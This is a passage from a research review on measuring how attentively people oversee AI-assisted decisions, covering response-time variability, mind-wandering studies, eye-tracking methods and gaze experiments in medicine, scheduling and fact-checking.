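- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It makes slow and fast people easier to compare, since spreads tend to grow with means. It is about 0.5 for both A and B.
- Residual variability is the standard deviation of what remains after subtracting the time each case would be expected to take. If the only expectation is the mean for easy or hard cases, it is 1.4 seconds for A and 20 for B.
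- Tau (τ) measures the slow tail of a person's times. The ex-Gaussian distribution treats each time as the sum of two random parts: one from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and one from an exponential distribution with mean τ. The overall mean is μ + τ and the variance is σ² + τ². With μ = 30, σ = 5 and τ = 10 seconds, the exponential part adds more than 30 seconds to about one case in twenty.

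Only residual variability distinguishes A from B, and how well it does so depends on the accuracy of the expected times. Any difficulty that the ratings miss stays in the residual and looks like mind-wandering. Tau has a similar weakness in real work, because occasional very hard cases and occasional daydreams both add to the tail of slow responses.

### Lapses in monotonous tasks

Psychologists who study lapses avoid the problem by using tasks in which every trial is nearly the same. In the metronome response task, which Seli and colleagues introduced in *Wandering minds and wavering rhythms* (2013), people press a button in time with a steady tone. They are occasionally interrupted and asked whether they were thinking about the task. In two independent samples, people's timing varied more over the five trials before they reported mind-wandering than over the five before they reported being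 on task.

The effect is real but small. Researchers repeated the task with 300 students on three Canadian campuses, each of whom heard 900 tones and answered 18 probes, and variability was again higher before reports of mind-wandering. When these reports were compared with reports of being on task, the correlation with variability was 0.13 for unintentional mind-wandering and 0.19 for deliberate mind-wandering, or about 2% and 4% of the variance. In a model that also accounted for how far the session had gone, the correlation was 0.09, or less than 1% of the variance. Experience with drumming or rhythm games predicted steady timing more strongly, at 0.28, so the task partly measures a skill unrelated to attention on the day.

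Bastian and Sackur (2013), in *Mind wandering at the fingertips*, found a similar difference in another task. They reanalysed data from 106 people who saw a digit every two seconds and pressed a key for every digit except 3. Over the eight trials before people reported on their attention, either when probed or spontaneously, the coefficient of variation of their response times averaged 0.204 when they said their minds had wandered and 0.171 when they said they were on task. That gap is about a third of a standard deviation. If someone were given one stretch of each kind and guessed that the more variable one was the lapse, they would be right roughly 60% of the time.

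Bastian and Sackur then calculated the index continuously, over a sliding window of eight trials, and found that reports of mind-wandering tended to occur near its peaks. This makes variability attractive for monitoring, because a system could in principle use it to track people's attention without asking them anything. But Bastian and Sackur had to leave out the first trial after each interruption, since people took about 640 milliseconds on it instead of the usual 500. A radiologist who has just put down the phone will probably also be slow on her next scan, even if she gives it her full attention.

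McVay and Kane (2012) studied the slow tail of response times, measured by tau, in *Drifting from slow to "D'oh!"*. They tested 288 students, half of them on a task in which they pressed a key for frequent words and held back for rare ones. They combined this half with an earlier sample, for a total of 386 people. Those who reported more mind-wandering had a larger tau. Mind-wandering and working-memory capacity together accounted for 11% of the differences in tau between people. McVay and Kane warn against equating tau with lapses of attention, since slow responses have many causes.

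McVay and Kane also looked at runs of 20 trials for a pattern that would reveal a lapse as it happened. People who sped up just before a rare word were more likely to press by mistake, but neither speeding up nor slowing down predicted whether they would report mind-wandering. Only the overall pace of a run did, and people more often reported being on task after runs slower than their own average. McVay and Kane tested trends in speed, so the result does not contradict Bastian and Sackur's finding about the spread of response times. It does show that different response-time patterns can precede errors and reports of mind-wandering.

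The other half of the 288 students responded only to the rare words. Their minds wandered just as often, on about 53% of probes. But the correlation between a person's rate of mind-wandering and the variability of their response times was 0.05, compared with 0.25 in the version that required constant responses. The link seems to depend on people responding constantly, which they don't do when reviewing documents.

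Individual moments are even harder to classify. Godwin, Smith and Schumacher (2023), in *Beyond mind wandering*, had 31 students do the metronome task in a brain scanner. On average, response times varied least when students were on task, more when they were having thoughts about the task, more again when they were thinking about other things, and most when they were drowsy and inattentive. But response times were also sometimes steady while students were thinking about something else and erratic while they were concentrating.

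### From tapping to reviewing

An overseer may judge 30 long, varied cases in a day, while a student in a laboratory gives hundreds of nearly identical responses in half an hour. The most immediate problem is that variability is hard to estimate precisely from so few cases. Even for normally distributed data, a standard deviation estimated from eight cases has a standard error of about 27% of its value, compared with 5% for 200 cases. A sliding window of eight scans might also cover an hour's work and several levels of difficulty, so a peak in the variability index could just reflect a mix of easy and hard cases.

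Short lapses are also harder to detect from response times on long cases. If a radiologist's mind wanders for five seconds during the four minutes she spends reading a scan, her total time barely changes. The same lapse would stand out in a task where each response takes half a second.

People who lose attention may speed up instead of becoming slow or erratic. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people read a passage one word at a time and pressed a key to move on. Runs of unusually fast key presses preceded mind-wandering and were associated with worse comprehension afterwards. An inattentive reviewer could likewise approve one draft after another quickly, with very little variability in response time. The review also reports that attempts to replicate some of the speed patterns have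 failed, and that predicting lapses from response speed only works within monotonous tasks.

Lapses of attention can also slow people down on hard cases, which the variance split would count as adjustment. *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty* reports that people's minds wandered more as texts got harder, across a difficulty range of nine US school grades. A reviewer who keeps losing the thread of difficult documents and has to restart paragraphs will take longer on them. Her lapses would raise the variance between difficulty levels, and she would look like Reviewer A.

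There is also a reason to expect the opposite. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* describes a theory that readers whose minds are wandering become less sensitive to features of the text, such as how common its words are. Difficulty should then explain a smaller share of the variation in their response times. It is unknown which effect is larger in professional review. If the difficulty ratings are sound and there are enough cases, response times that don't follow difficulty at all are a stronger reason for concern than a high share is for reassurance.

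Response times also depend on how far into a session a case appears. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025) found this trend in pooled data from 68 research reports. Practice, however, makes people faster. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), tired drivers reacted faster on their second drive, probably because they had got used to the task, although the researchers had expected them to slow down. Practice and fatigue can therefore mask each other's effects on the average response time. And if a reviewer speeds up steadily over a session, that trend alone increases the standard deviation of her response times, as *Variability as a Predictor* (2014) points out, even if she never loses focus.

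### How much difficulty explains in a realistic task

Reviewer A's 99.5% is far higher than we should expect from real people. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) gives a more realistic figure. In the experiment, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Davidson set the difficulty in advance through the wording. People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, and they had to weigh other features, than when only one post contained a slur and the choice was easy.

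On average, people therefore slowed down in the right places. But after Davidson adjusted for each person's usual pace and the order of the pairs, everything he had varied in the posts explained only about 6.6% of the variance in the logarithm of their times. That figure leaves out combinations of features, so it somewhat underestimates what the cases contributed. Most of the remaining 93% must have come from elsewhere, including reading speed on the day, personal reactions to a topic and distractions at home. This much unexplained variation is evidently normal, so treating it as a measure of inattention would lead an employer to suspect nearly everyone.

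Davidson also gave the same pairs to six AI models and recorded how much reasoning each one wrote before choosing. For single decisions, the length of this reasoning correlated only 0.15 to 0.19 with people's times. When he averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Reasoning length could therefore independently rate which *kinds* of case are hard, but it would be a poor guide to any single case. Taking the rating from the AI that the reviewer is checking would be risky, because a case on which that AI was quickly and confidently wrong would count as easy.

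### Variability in AI-assisted review

Very few studies of AI-assisted review set out to measure variability in response times. No published study appears to have separated the variation that comes from adjusting to hard cases from the variation that comes from losing attention, and tested whether either predicts the errors overseers catch. *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with a coding agent, comes close only in reporting that participants who found a defect paused more without typing. Most of the usable figures come from medical papers from 2025 and 2026, written to show how much time AI saves.

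Sleep technologists' work resembles the laboratory tasks because they label one short stretch of an overnight recording after another. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), they took 0.3 seconds longer, about 13% of their average decision time, on stretches of standard recordings where the recommended label was wrong. For recordings from sensors that patients had attached themselves, the difference was 0.1 seconds. The technologists may have sensed that something was wrong, or the wrong recommendations may have fallen on the more ambiguous stretches, which would have taken longer anyway.

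AI assistance can also cut a reviewer's longest response times. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a reader with 17 years of experience took a median of 9 seconds per case without AI, and the middle half of the times ranged from 4 to 40 seconds. With AI, the median was 3 seconds and the middle half ranged from 2 to 4. The AI may have reduced needless hesitation, or it may have discouraged a careful look at the cases that used to take 40 seconds. Diagnostic accuracy across the whole group of readers did not change significantly, but that doesn't show how AI affected this reader's accuracy on the hardest cases.

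In another study, the spread of reading times shrank with AI only roughly in proportion to the average. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* gives means and standard deviations for three groups of radiologists in Singapore. Consultants averaged 81.0 seconds per mammogram without AI and 70.2 with it, but their coefficient of variation was 0.45 both times. It fell from 0.47 to 0.46 for senior residents and from 0.60 to 0.58 for junior residents.

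The variance split gives a different picture. Without AI, the consultants averaged 88.1 seconds on mammograms with cancer and 73.1 on those without, and the presence of cancer explains about 4% of the variance in their times. With AI, they averaged 57.5 seconds on mammograms without cancer, and the published averages imply about 82 on those with it. The share rises to about 15%. (These figures pool several consultants, so the total variance includes differences between people, and an obvious cancer is not a hard case.)

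AI may have made the consultants better at putting their time where it was needed, or they may equally have been following the AI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, radiologists took a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, 30 on those it had left unclassified and 99 on those that set off its "safety net" warning. Some of the examinations tagged as normal were presumably easier to read, but a radiologist who read less carefully whenever she saw the "normal" tag would produce the same pattern. Her times would then vary with difficulty even though she hadn't judged it herself.

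Difficulty ratings for AI-assisted work therefore have to be independent of both the AI's labels and the reviewer's response times. The informative cases are those where the difficulty rating and the AI's label disagree, such as a subtle cancer that the AI has labeled normal. A reviewer who monitors her own understanding will probably slow down on such a case, while one who relies on the label probably won't.

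Researchers sometimes treat low variability as a mark of quality. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students compare 60 pairs of AI-written stories. One took a median of 108 seconds per pair, while the slowest took 418. At about 450 words a story, 108 seconds means reading 500 words a minute with no time left for the six judgements required. The researchers kept this student's data, partly because the student was a professional reader and partly because the pace was consistent. Expertise is a reasonable explanation for the speed, but the steady pace adds little support for it, because someone who skimmed every pair would also be steady. The seven students agreed with one another hardly more than chance, so there was no accepted answer to check the fast student's judgements against.

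### Estimating both components together

Real cases differ in length, order and many other ways besides difficulty, and reviewers rarely all see the same ones. A mixed model can account for these differences because it estimates both average effects and individual departures from them. It works better on the logarithm of the times, because raw times are very skewed. In Spillner and colleagues' dropout experiment, the mean time for a final decision was 13.2 seconds, more than twice the median, and the standard deviation was 29.5 seconds, so a few very long times would dominate any analysis of the variance. Logarithms also make equal proportional changes count equally, so going from 20 to 30 seconds counts the same as going from 60 to 90.

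For reviewer i and case j, a suitable model is

ln Tᵢⱼ = m + uᵢ + (b + vᵢ)dⱼ + cⱼ + g·kᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ, where eᵢⱼ has mean 0 and variance σᵢ²

- m is the overall average, and uᵢ is how much slower or faster than average this reviewer is.
- dⱼ is the independent difficulty rating. The average reviewer's log time rises by b for each unit of difficulty, and vᵢ is this reviewer's departure from that.
- cⱼ covers anything else about the case that slows everyone down, such as its length.
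- kᵢⱼ is the case's position in the reviewer's session, and g is the effect of practice or fatigue per case.
- eᵢⱼ is what remains, and σᵢ is this reviewer's residual variability.

The two components for reviewer i are then (b + vᵢ)² × Var(d), the variance explained by difficulty, and σᵢ², the variance the model leaves unexplained. With easy cases coded 0 and hard ones 1, Reviewer A's slope b + vᵢ would be about 1.1, meaning she takes three times as long on hard cases. Reviewer B's slope would be 0 and his σᵢ about 0.55, so his times would typically differ from his own average by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. Unlike the share of variance, the slope has a sign, so a negative slope would show that a reviewer rushed the hard cases.

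Standard mixed models give everyone the same σ, so they cannot show whether one person's response times vary more than another's. *Mixed-effects location-scale model based on generalized hyperbolic distribution* (2022) calls them inadequate for studying variability within a person. Location-scale models let each person have their own average and their own spread, and *Toward Filling a Critical Knowledge Gap* (2025) fits one to the times people took on data-visualisation tasks. The same method would suit overseers' logs if several people reviewed each case. If only one person reviews each case, the model cannot separate cⱼ from eᵢⱼ, and a reviewer who happened to receive unusual cases will seem inattentive.

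A single σᵢ also assumes that a reviewer behaves the same way all day, but she may read carefully until mid-afternoon and then start approving drafts on sight. Wallin and Bhaktha (2026), in *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points*, developed a model for computerised tests that estimates where in the test such a shift occurred for each person, and how uncertain that estimate is. The model detects changes in typical response times, so it could detect the switch to rapid approval. It would miss a reviewer whose average time stayed the same while her times stopped varying with case difficulty.

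## How eye-tracking measures attention to an explanation against attention to the source data

Response times show how long a reviewer spent on a case, but not what she looked at. A radiologist who took a minute might have compared the AI's explanation with the scan, or might have read only the explanation. An eye tracker can distinguish the two. However, researchers make several choices when they turn a recording of someone's eyes into a finding, such as that she spent a quarter of her time on the explanation, and each choice can change the finding.

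### From the camera to fixations

Most trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film it. Software finds the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and works out the direction of gaze from their positions. Eyes differ, so the person usually begins by looking at one or more targets in known places while the software adjusts its estimates. This step is also called calibration, but it is unrelated to the calibration of confidence.

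Researchers can measure an eye tracker's accuracy directly by comparing the recorded gaze position with the true position of a target (*Enhancing precision in human neuroscience*). Over the 234 calibrations in *A neuroimaging dataset combining movie-watching, eye-tracking, sensorimotor mapping, and cognitive tasks*, the average error was 0.46 degrees, and the largest error in each calibration averaged 1.03 degrees. On a screen 60 centimetres away, those angles correspond to about half a centimetre and just over a centimetre. That is accurate enough to tell whether someone is looking at a scan or a panel beside it, but often not which of two lines of small text they are reading.

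Accuracy can also worsen during a session as people shift in their seats or their glasses slip. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 study of people reading chest radiographs with AI, used eye-tracking glasses with a single calibration target, and the researchers recalibrated them whenever tracking visibly drifted. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* recommends measuring data quality in every recording instead of relying on a pilot, and reporting accuracy even for trackers that need no calibration.

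The tracker produces a stream of gaze positions. The glasses in the radiograph study recorded 100 per second, or 6,000 for a one-minute case. Eyes move in quick jumps, during which people take in very little, and rest between them. These rests are called fixations, and a filter separates them from the jumps. One common type of filter counts a run of samples as a fixation if it stays within a small region for a minimum time. Another counts any movement above a certain speed as a jump and the rest as fixations.

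The filter's settings affect how many fixations are counted. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026), a study of programmers reading code, recorded 120 gaze samples per second and used a filter with a minimum duration of 10 milliseconds and a maximum spread of 125 pixels. Samples arrived about 8 milliseconds apart, so the minimum excluded almost nothing, and 125 pixels is about five times the font size. If a programmer's eyes rest for 200 milliseconds on one word and then for 200 milliseconds on another word 80 pixels away, a filter with a 125-pixel limit may count one fixation where a 50-pixel limit would count two. The total fixation time barely changes, so it is a safer measure than the number of fixations.

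Eye-tracking papers often don't fully report the settings used to produce their results. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review of 23 studies, found that only nine clearly identified the method used to detect fixations or jumps, and only seven fully reported its thresholds. Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023) had already set out what researchers should report in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*.

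### From fixations to areas of interest

Researchers next assign each fixation to an area of interest. The radiograph study had three: the radiograph, the AI's recommendation and the place where a card with supporting evidence could appear. These areas stayed in the same place for every case. Scrolling makes the assignment harder, so the programming study recorded the file, line and column a person was looking at, which kept each fixation attached to its text as the code moved up the screen. The camera in eye-tracking glasses turns with the wearer's head, so the software has to locate the screen in the video before it can locate the gaze on the screen.

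Tracking error affects small or adjacent areas most. If an explanation sits directly below the AI's advice, a one-centimetre error can cause the tracker to record someone reading the explanation as reading the advice. Researchers can leave a gap between the areas or combine them, but if they combine them, they can't measure attention to each one separately.

Lost samples can also distort a comparison. Suppose a radiologist spends 30 seconds on the explanation and 120 on the scan, so the explanation gets 20% of her time. The tracker loses 10% of the samples from the explanation and 30% from the scan. It may lose more from the scan because her eyelids cover more of the pupil when she looks down at it. It then records 27 seconds on the explanation and 84 on the scan, which raises the explanation's measured share to 24%.

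From the assigned fixations, researchers calculate some or all of these measures:

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What they usually take it to indicate | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Total fixation time in an area | Effort spent on that material | More text, confusion or daydreaming |
| Share of fixation time | Dwell time divided by fixation time in all areas | Priority given to that material | A change in time spent on anything else |
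| Number of visits | How often the gaze enters an area | Rechecking | Forgetting what was there |
| Switches between areas | How often the gaze moves directly from one area to another | Comparing the two | Areas that lie side by side |
| Time to first fixation | Delay before the gaze first reaches an area | How quickly it attracts attention | Its position on the screen |

In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists read chest radiographs with and without an AI's marks. With the marks, they first looked at the lesion about 1.3 seconds sooner and then spent longer looking at it. The marks evidently helped them find the lesion, but the extra viewing time doesn't show whether they were checking the AI's finding or just looking at the marked spot.

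### The explanation share

For an overseer, the most relevant comparison is between the AI's account and the material it is about. Let E be the fixation time on the AI's advice and explanation, and D the fixation time on the source data. The explanation share is

E / (E + D)

The explanation's share of viewing time is the time a reviewer spends looking at the AI's explanation divided by the total time spent looking at the explanation and the source data. It is 0 for someone who looks only at the source data and 1 for someone who looks only at the explanation. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on the explanation and 80 on the source data has the same share, 0.2, as one who spends 2 seconds and 8, so the share is hard to interpret without the viewing times.

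Larger areas would collect more fixations even if people looked around at random. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the gaze an area received by the gaze expected by chance, which for random looking is the proportion of the screen it fills:

corrected attention = share of fixation time / share of screen area

Random looking would produce a score of 1. Suppose an advice panel fills 10% of the screen and receives 19% of the fixation time, so its score is 19/10, or 1.9. A designer then adds explanations, which enlarge the panel to 15% of the screen and raise its share of fixation time to 24%. People now spend more of their time on the panel, but its score falls to 1.6 because its area grew by a larger proportion than its fixation time.

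Correcting for screen area is useful for measuring how strongly part of a screen attracts attention. It is less useful for judging how thoroughly someone checked, because reading a patient's chart takes the same time whether it fills half the screen or all of it. Random looking is also a crude baseline, because people tend to favour the middle of a screen and skip blank space. The time they need for a passage depends more on its words than on its area, so seconds per word would often be a better correction for text.

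### Gaze in the nurse-scheduling study

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, October 2026) gives enough detail to calculate the explanation share. The study tested a prototype with 16 hospital staff, of whom 12 were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four were registered nurses. They saw a plan for a fictitious ward of 22 nurses and six suggestions for improving it, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. The prototype generated the suggestions with fixed rules, using AI forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences.

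Rollwagen and colleagues had each participant decide whether to accept each of 12 suggestions, six with explanations and six without, and balanced the order across participants. An explanation was a short phrase such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud as they worked. The three areas of interest were the suggestions with any explanations, a list of broken scheduling rules, and the shift plan, which served as the source data.

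| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions and explanations, mean time | 28.3 s | 42.3 s |
| Broken rules, mean time | 10.5 s | 15.6 s |
| Shift plan, mean time | 123.7 s | 103.8 s |
| Sum of the three means | 162.5 s | 161.7 s |
| Median share of fixation time on suggestions | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of fixation time on shift plan | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, mean out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
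| Confidence, mean out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The changes in the shares for the suggestions and the shift plan were both statistically significant. They are not independent, because the shares for the three areas add up to 100% and a rise in one requires a fall elsewhere. Neither the number of suggestions accepted nor confidence changed significantly.

Calculated from the mean times, the explanation share was 28.31 / (28.31 + 123.71) = 0.19 without explanations and 42.27 / (42.27 + 103.84) = 0.29 with them. This probably overstates the increase, since the people who took longest count most towards a mean time. Starting from the mean of each participant's fixation shares instead gives 0.20 and 0.27.

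The extra time on the suggestions came from more fixations rather than longer ones. Dividing mean time by mean number of fixations gives about 0.18 seconds per fixation in both versions. Rollwagen and colleagues do not report which filter they used to detect fixations, so this figure deserves less weight than the total times. They also put the advice and its explanation in the same area of interest, so it is impossible to tell how much of the extra time went on the explanations.

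### Did the explanations replace checking?

Rollwagen and colleagues interpret the change in gaze in two ways. In the results, they suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the shift plan by eye. In the discussion, they argue that explanations replaced independent checking and mainly reassured people. The first would be an improvement and the second a hazard, but people would spend less time looking at the shift plan in either case.

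Another possible reason for the increase is that the version with explanations had more to read. The one explanation that Rollwagen and colleagues translate in full has six words in English. Six explanations of that length would take about nine seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and people spent 14 seconds longer on the suggestions. Even if they had looked at the plan for as long as before, those 14 seconds would have raised the explanation share from 0.19 to 0.25. Extra reading alone could therefore account for about two thirds of the increase.

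The rest depends on the 20-second fall in mean time on the plan. Individual times varied widely, with standard deviations of 82 seconds without explanations and 67 with them, and Rollwagen and colleagues say that absolute times did not reliably change. The average total stayed almost the same, which fits people taking time away from the plan better than it fits them spending extra time reading. But a 14-second increase could easily go undetected among 16 people whose times differed this much.

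I would expect reassured people to accept more suggestions or feel surer of their decisions, and neither happened.

Three participants also missed the explanations entirely, so there is only weak evidence that the explanations reassured people. An explanation could still have stopped someone from checking a suggestion they would have accepted anyway.

More detailed gaze data would help distinguish these possibilities. To check a suggestion that a nurse should have 7 March off, a planner has to look at the cells showing that nurse's other shifts and how many colleagues would remain on duty. If explanations made checking more efficient, planners would probably still look at those cells but spend less time on the rest of the plan. If explanations displaced checking, planners would probably skip some of the relevant cells too. If explanations only added more to read, planners would probably look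 at the plan for as long as before.

Researchers could also add a version with filler text of the same length. If filler drew as much gaze away from the plan as real explanations did, the content of the explanations could not be the reason. Most importantly, researchers could include some deliberately bad suggestions with plausible explanations, because Rollwagen and colleagues counted how many suggestions people accepted but not how many they should have accepted. If people looked at the plan less but rejected just as many bad suggestions, looking less probably did little harm.

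### How much checking a case deserves

Even with such data, researchers need a benchmark for how much inspection a case warranted before they can judge whether an explanation share of 0.29 is good or bad. The same share could be too high for a suggestion that leaves a night shift short of staff and needlessly low for one that swaps two equivalent shifts.

*Attention and complacency* (2000), by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, argues that missing a fault doesn't establish that someone supervising automated machinery was complacent, though psychologists often drew that conclusion. Someone watching several instruments can look at only one at a time, and a sensible observer looks least often at those that rarely need attention. She will sometimes miss a rare fault because she was rightly looking at something else. To establish complacency, researchers would also have to show that she looked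 at the instrument less often than an ideal observer would have. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki add that bad system design may be to blame for so-called complacent behaviour.

For a fluctuating gauge, sampling theory provides a starting point. If its fastest regular fluctuation takes ten seconds, someone has to look at least every five seconds to follow it. A shift plan doesn't fluctuate, so the benchmark has to come from the risk of error. As a simple rule, a check is worth making if

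chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of suggestions are wrong, a check catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each mistake takes an hour to put right. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, so the planner should spend no longer than that on it. If an explanation helps her recognise sound suggestions, and only 1% of those she judges sound are wrong, checking one of them saves an average of about 29 seconds. Explanations justify shorter checks only if they are more convincing for sound suggestions than for wrong ones.

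The right benchmark is disputed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule above, people should check less as errors become rarer. When the paper applied its model to data from an earlier experiment, it found that people with consistently reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they would have with the best strategy. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring.

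According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The explanation share leaves out time spent on other tasks, so it could be the same for a planner with a quiet afternoon and one who is also answering the ward telephone.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking what information a check requires instead of how long it should take. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey did this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something failed, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could verify the diagnosis by clicking to reveal readings such as tank levels and gas flows, each of which stayed visible for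 ten seconds. For every diagnosis, Bahner and colleagues listed the readings needed to verify it and calculated what proportion of them each student opened.

The students opened 60% of the necessary readings on average. The aid's final diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of the students followed it. During the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the necessary readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Only about six students caught it, so the exact figures are uncertain.

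Clicks show which readings a student opened, but clicking takes more effort than glancing. Eye-tracking could provide the same score without the extra effort. In the scheduling study, researchers could list the cells needed to check each suggestion and record the proportion each planner looked at. A planner who looked at all of them in ten seconds would score higher than one who spent two minutes on the wrong part of the plan.

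## What gaze studies of AI-assisted decisions have found

An overseer who senses that an AI's output is wrong should look at it for longer and go back to the source data to check. Researchers can test this by showing people both right and wrong outputs and comparing where they look. Few experiments have done this, and most of them were in medicine and had fewer than 40 participants. Their results depend heavily on the kind of mistake the AI makes.

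### Unsafe doses in intensive care

The most realistic of these experiments put 38 intensive-care doctors on a mock ward at Imperial College London. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reported where 19 of them looked, and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reported the decisions of all 38. Both papers describe the same experiment, so their agreement about gaze is not independent confirmation.

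Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A mannequin served as the patient, with a paper chart and a vital-signs monitor beside it, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctor examined the patient and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor could revise the prescription. The researchers had invented the six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

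The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They also asked for a senior colleague or a second opinion in 57% of the unsafe cases and 36% of the safe ones. Including those requests, they stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe recommendations. The abstract compares this 92% with the 29% for safe advice, but the 29% leaves out requests for help, so comparing 83% with 29% is fairer.

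The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a difference of 37%. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference of 25%, so the doctors did not ignore them. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the doctors did not clearly rely more on explanations when the advice was dangerous, but acknowledge that 19 people were too few to detect a difference of this size. The explanations were identical for safe and unsafe advice, so studying them closely would have done little to help the doctors spot a bad dose.

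The doctors looked no more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the doctors made no visible attempt to find out why the advice might be unsafe. However, the doctors had examined all three sources a few minutes earlier, and the errors were glaring. One recommendation sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A doctor who remembered that reading would not need to check it again. Not looking again would be more worrying if the error were too subtle to judge from memory, but the experiment did not include such an error.

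Gaze was also a poor guide to how much the advice changed the prescription. Nagendran and colleagues measured the AI's influence as

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who first chose 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 50/200, or 0.25. The number of fixations was not strongly related to this score for either drug, whether or not the advice was safe. The number of fixations was also unrelated to how useful the doctors said the explanations were. They rated explanations in general at 3.2 out of 4. With 19 people, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker link between ratings and gaze.

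The tracker failed for the other 19 doctors, most of them senior. Doctors with at least five years' experience made up 55% of the full group but only 32% of those with gaze data. By those percentages, the study lost gaze data for about 15 of its 21 senior doctors and four of its 17 juniors, so the gaze results describe mostly junior doctors. Festor and colleagues see no evidence that the loss biased the sample, but juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and seniors 28%.

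### Wrong advice beside the evidence

*Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler decision on more people. Its 54 participants, mostly women under 25, read 12 factual claims with supporting evidence and judged each one true or false. Four claims came without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice of similar length and format.

| | No AI | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
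|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, mean out of 7 | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental effort, mean out of 7 | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Right decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Advice made participants more confident whether it was right or wrong, but their accuracy did not change significantly. They were evidently not just copying the AI. There were only two possible answers, so 82% accuracy with incorrect advice means they went against it about four times out of five. They also went against correct advice almost a quarter of the time. Simply having an opinion to accept or reject may have reassured them.

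Correct advice reduced fixations on the claim and evidence compared with having no AI. Incorrect advice drew more fixations there than correct advice did, and people took longest to move on to the rating questions with incorrect advice. They looked more at the source data when the AI was wrong, as one would hope if they were monitoring their understanding.

The task made this easier than most real reviews do, because the evidence was short, appeared on the same screen as the advice, and couldn't have been memorised beforehand. Sun and colleagues also asked participants after each piece of advice whether the AI had been correct. Once participants knew this question was coming, they had a reason to check that a busy professional may not have.

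### Can gaze show whether a decision is right?

Sun and colleagues then trained seven kinds of statistical model to predict from gaze and pupil size whether each decision was correct. They tested the models on people whose data they had not used in training. Six of the seven had an accuracy of about 0.79, and the researchers conclude that eye-tracking provides robust information about whether a decision is correct.

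That conclusion is mistaken. Accuracy here is the proportion of decisions that the model correctly labels as right or wrong. Participants were right on 78%, 77% and 82% of decisions in the three conditions, or 79% overall. A model that ignored the gaze data and labelled every decision "right" would therefore also have an accuracy of 0.79, but it would miss all the mistakes, which an employer would want to find.

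The models' other main score, F1, has the same weakness. F1 is the harmonic mean of the proportion of decisions labelled "right" that were right and the proportion of right decisions that the model labelled "right". For a model that labels every decision "right", these proportions are 0.79 and 1, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.79 × 1 / (0.79 + 1) = 0.88. Most of the trained models also scored 0.88.

The area under the curve is harder to inflate in this way. It is calculated from a model's scores just as it is from a person's confidence, so a model that gives every decision the same score gets 0.5, no matter how often people are right.

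| Model, using gaze data from all conditions | Accuracy | F1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "right" | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

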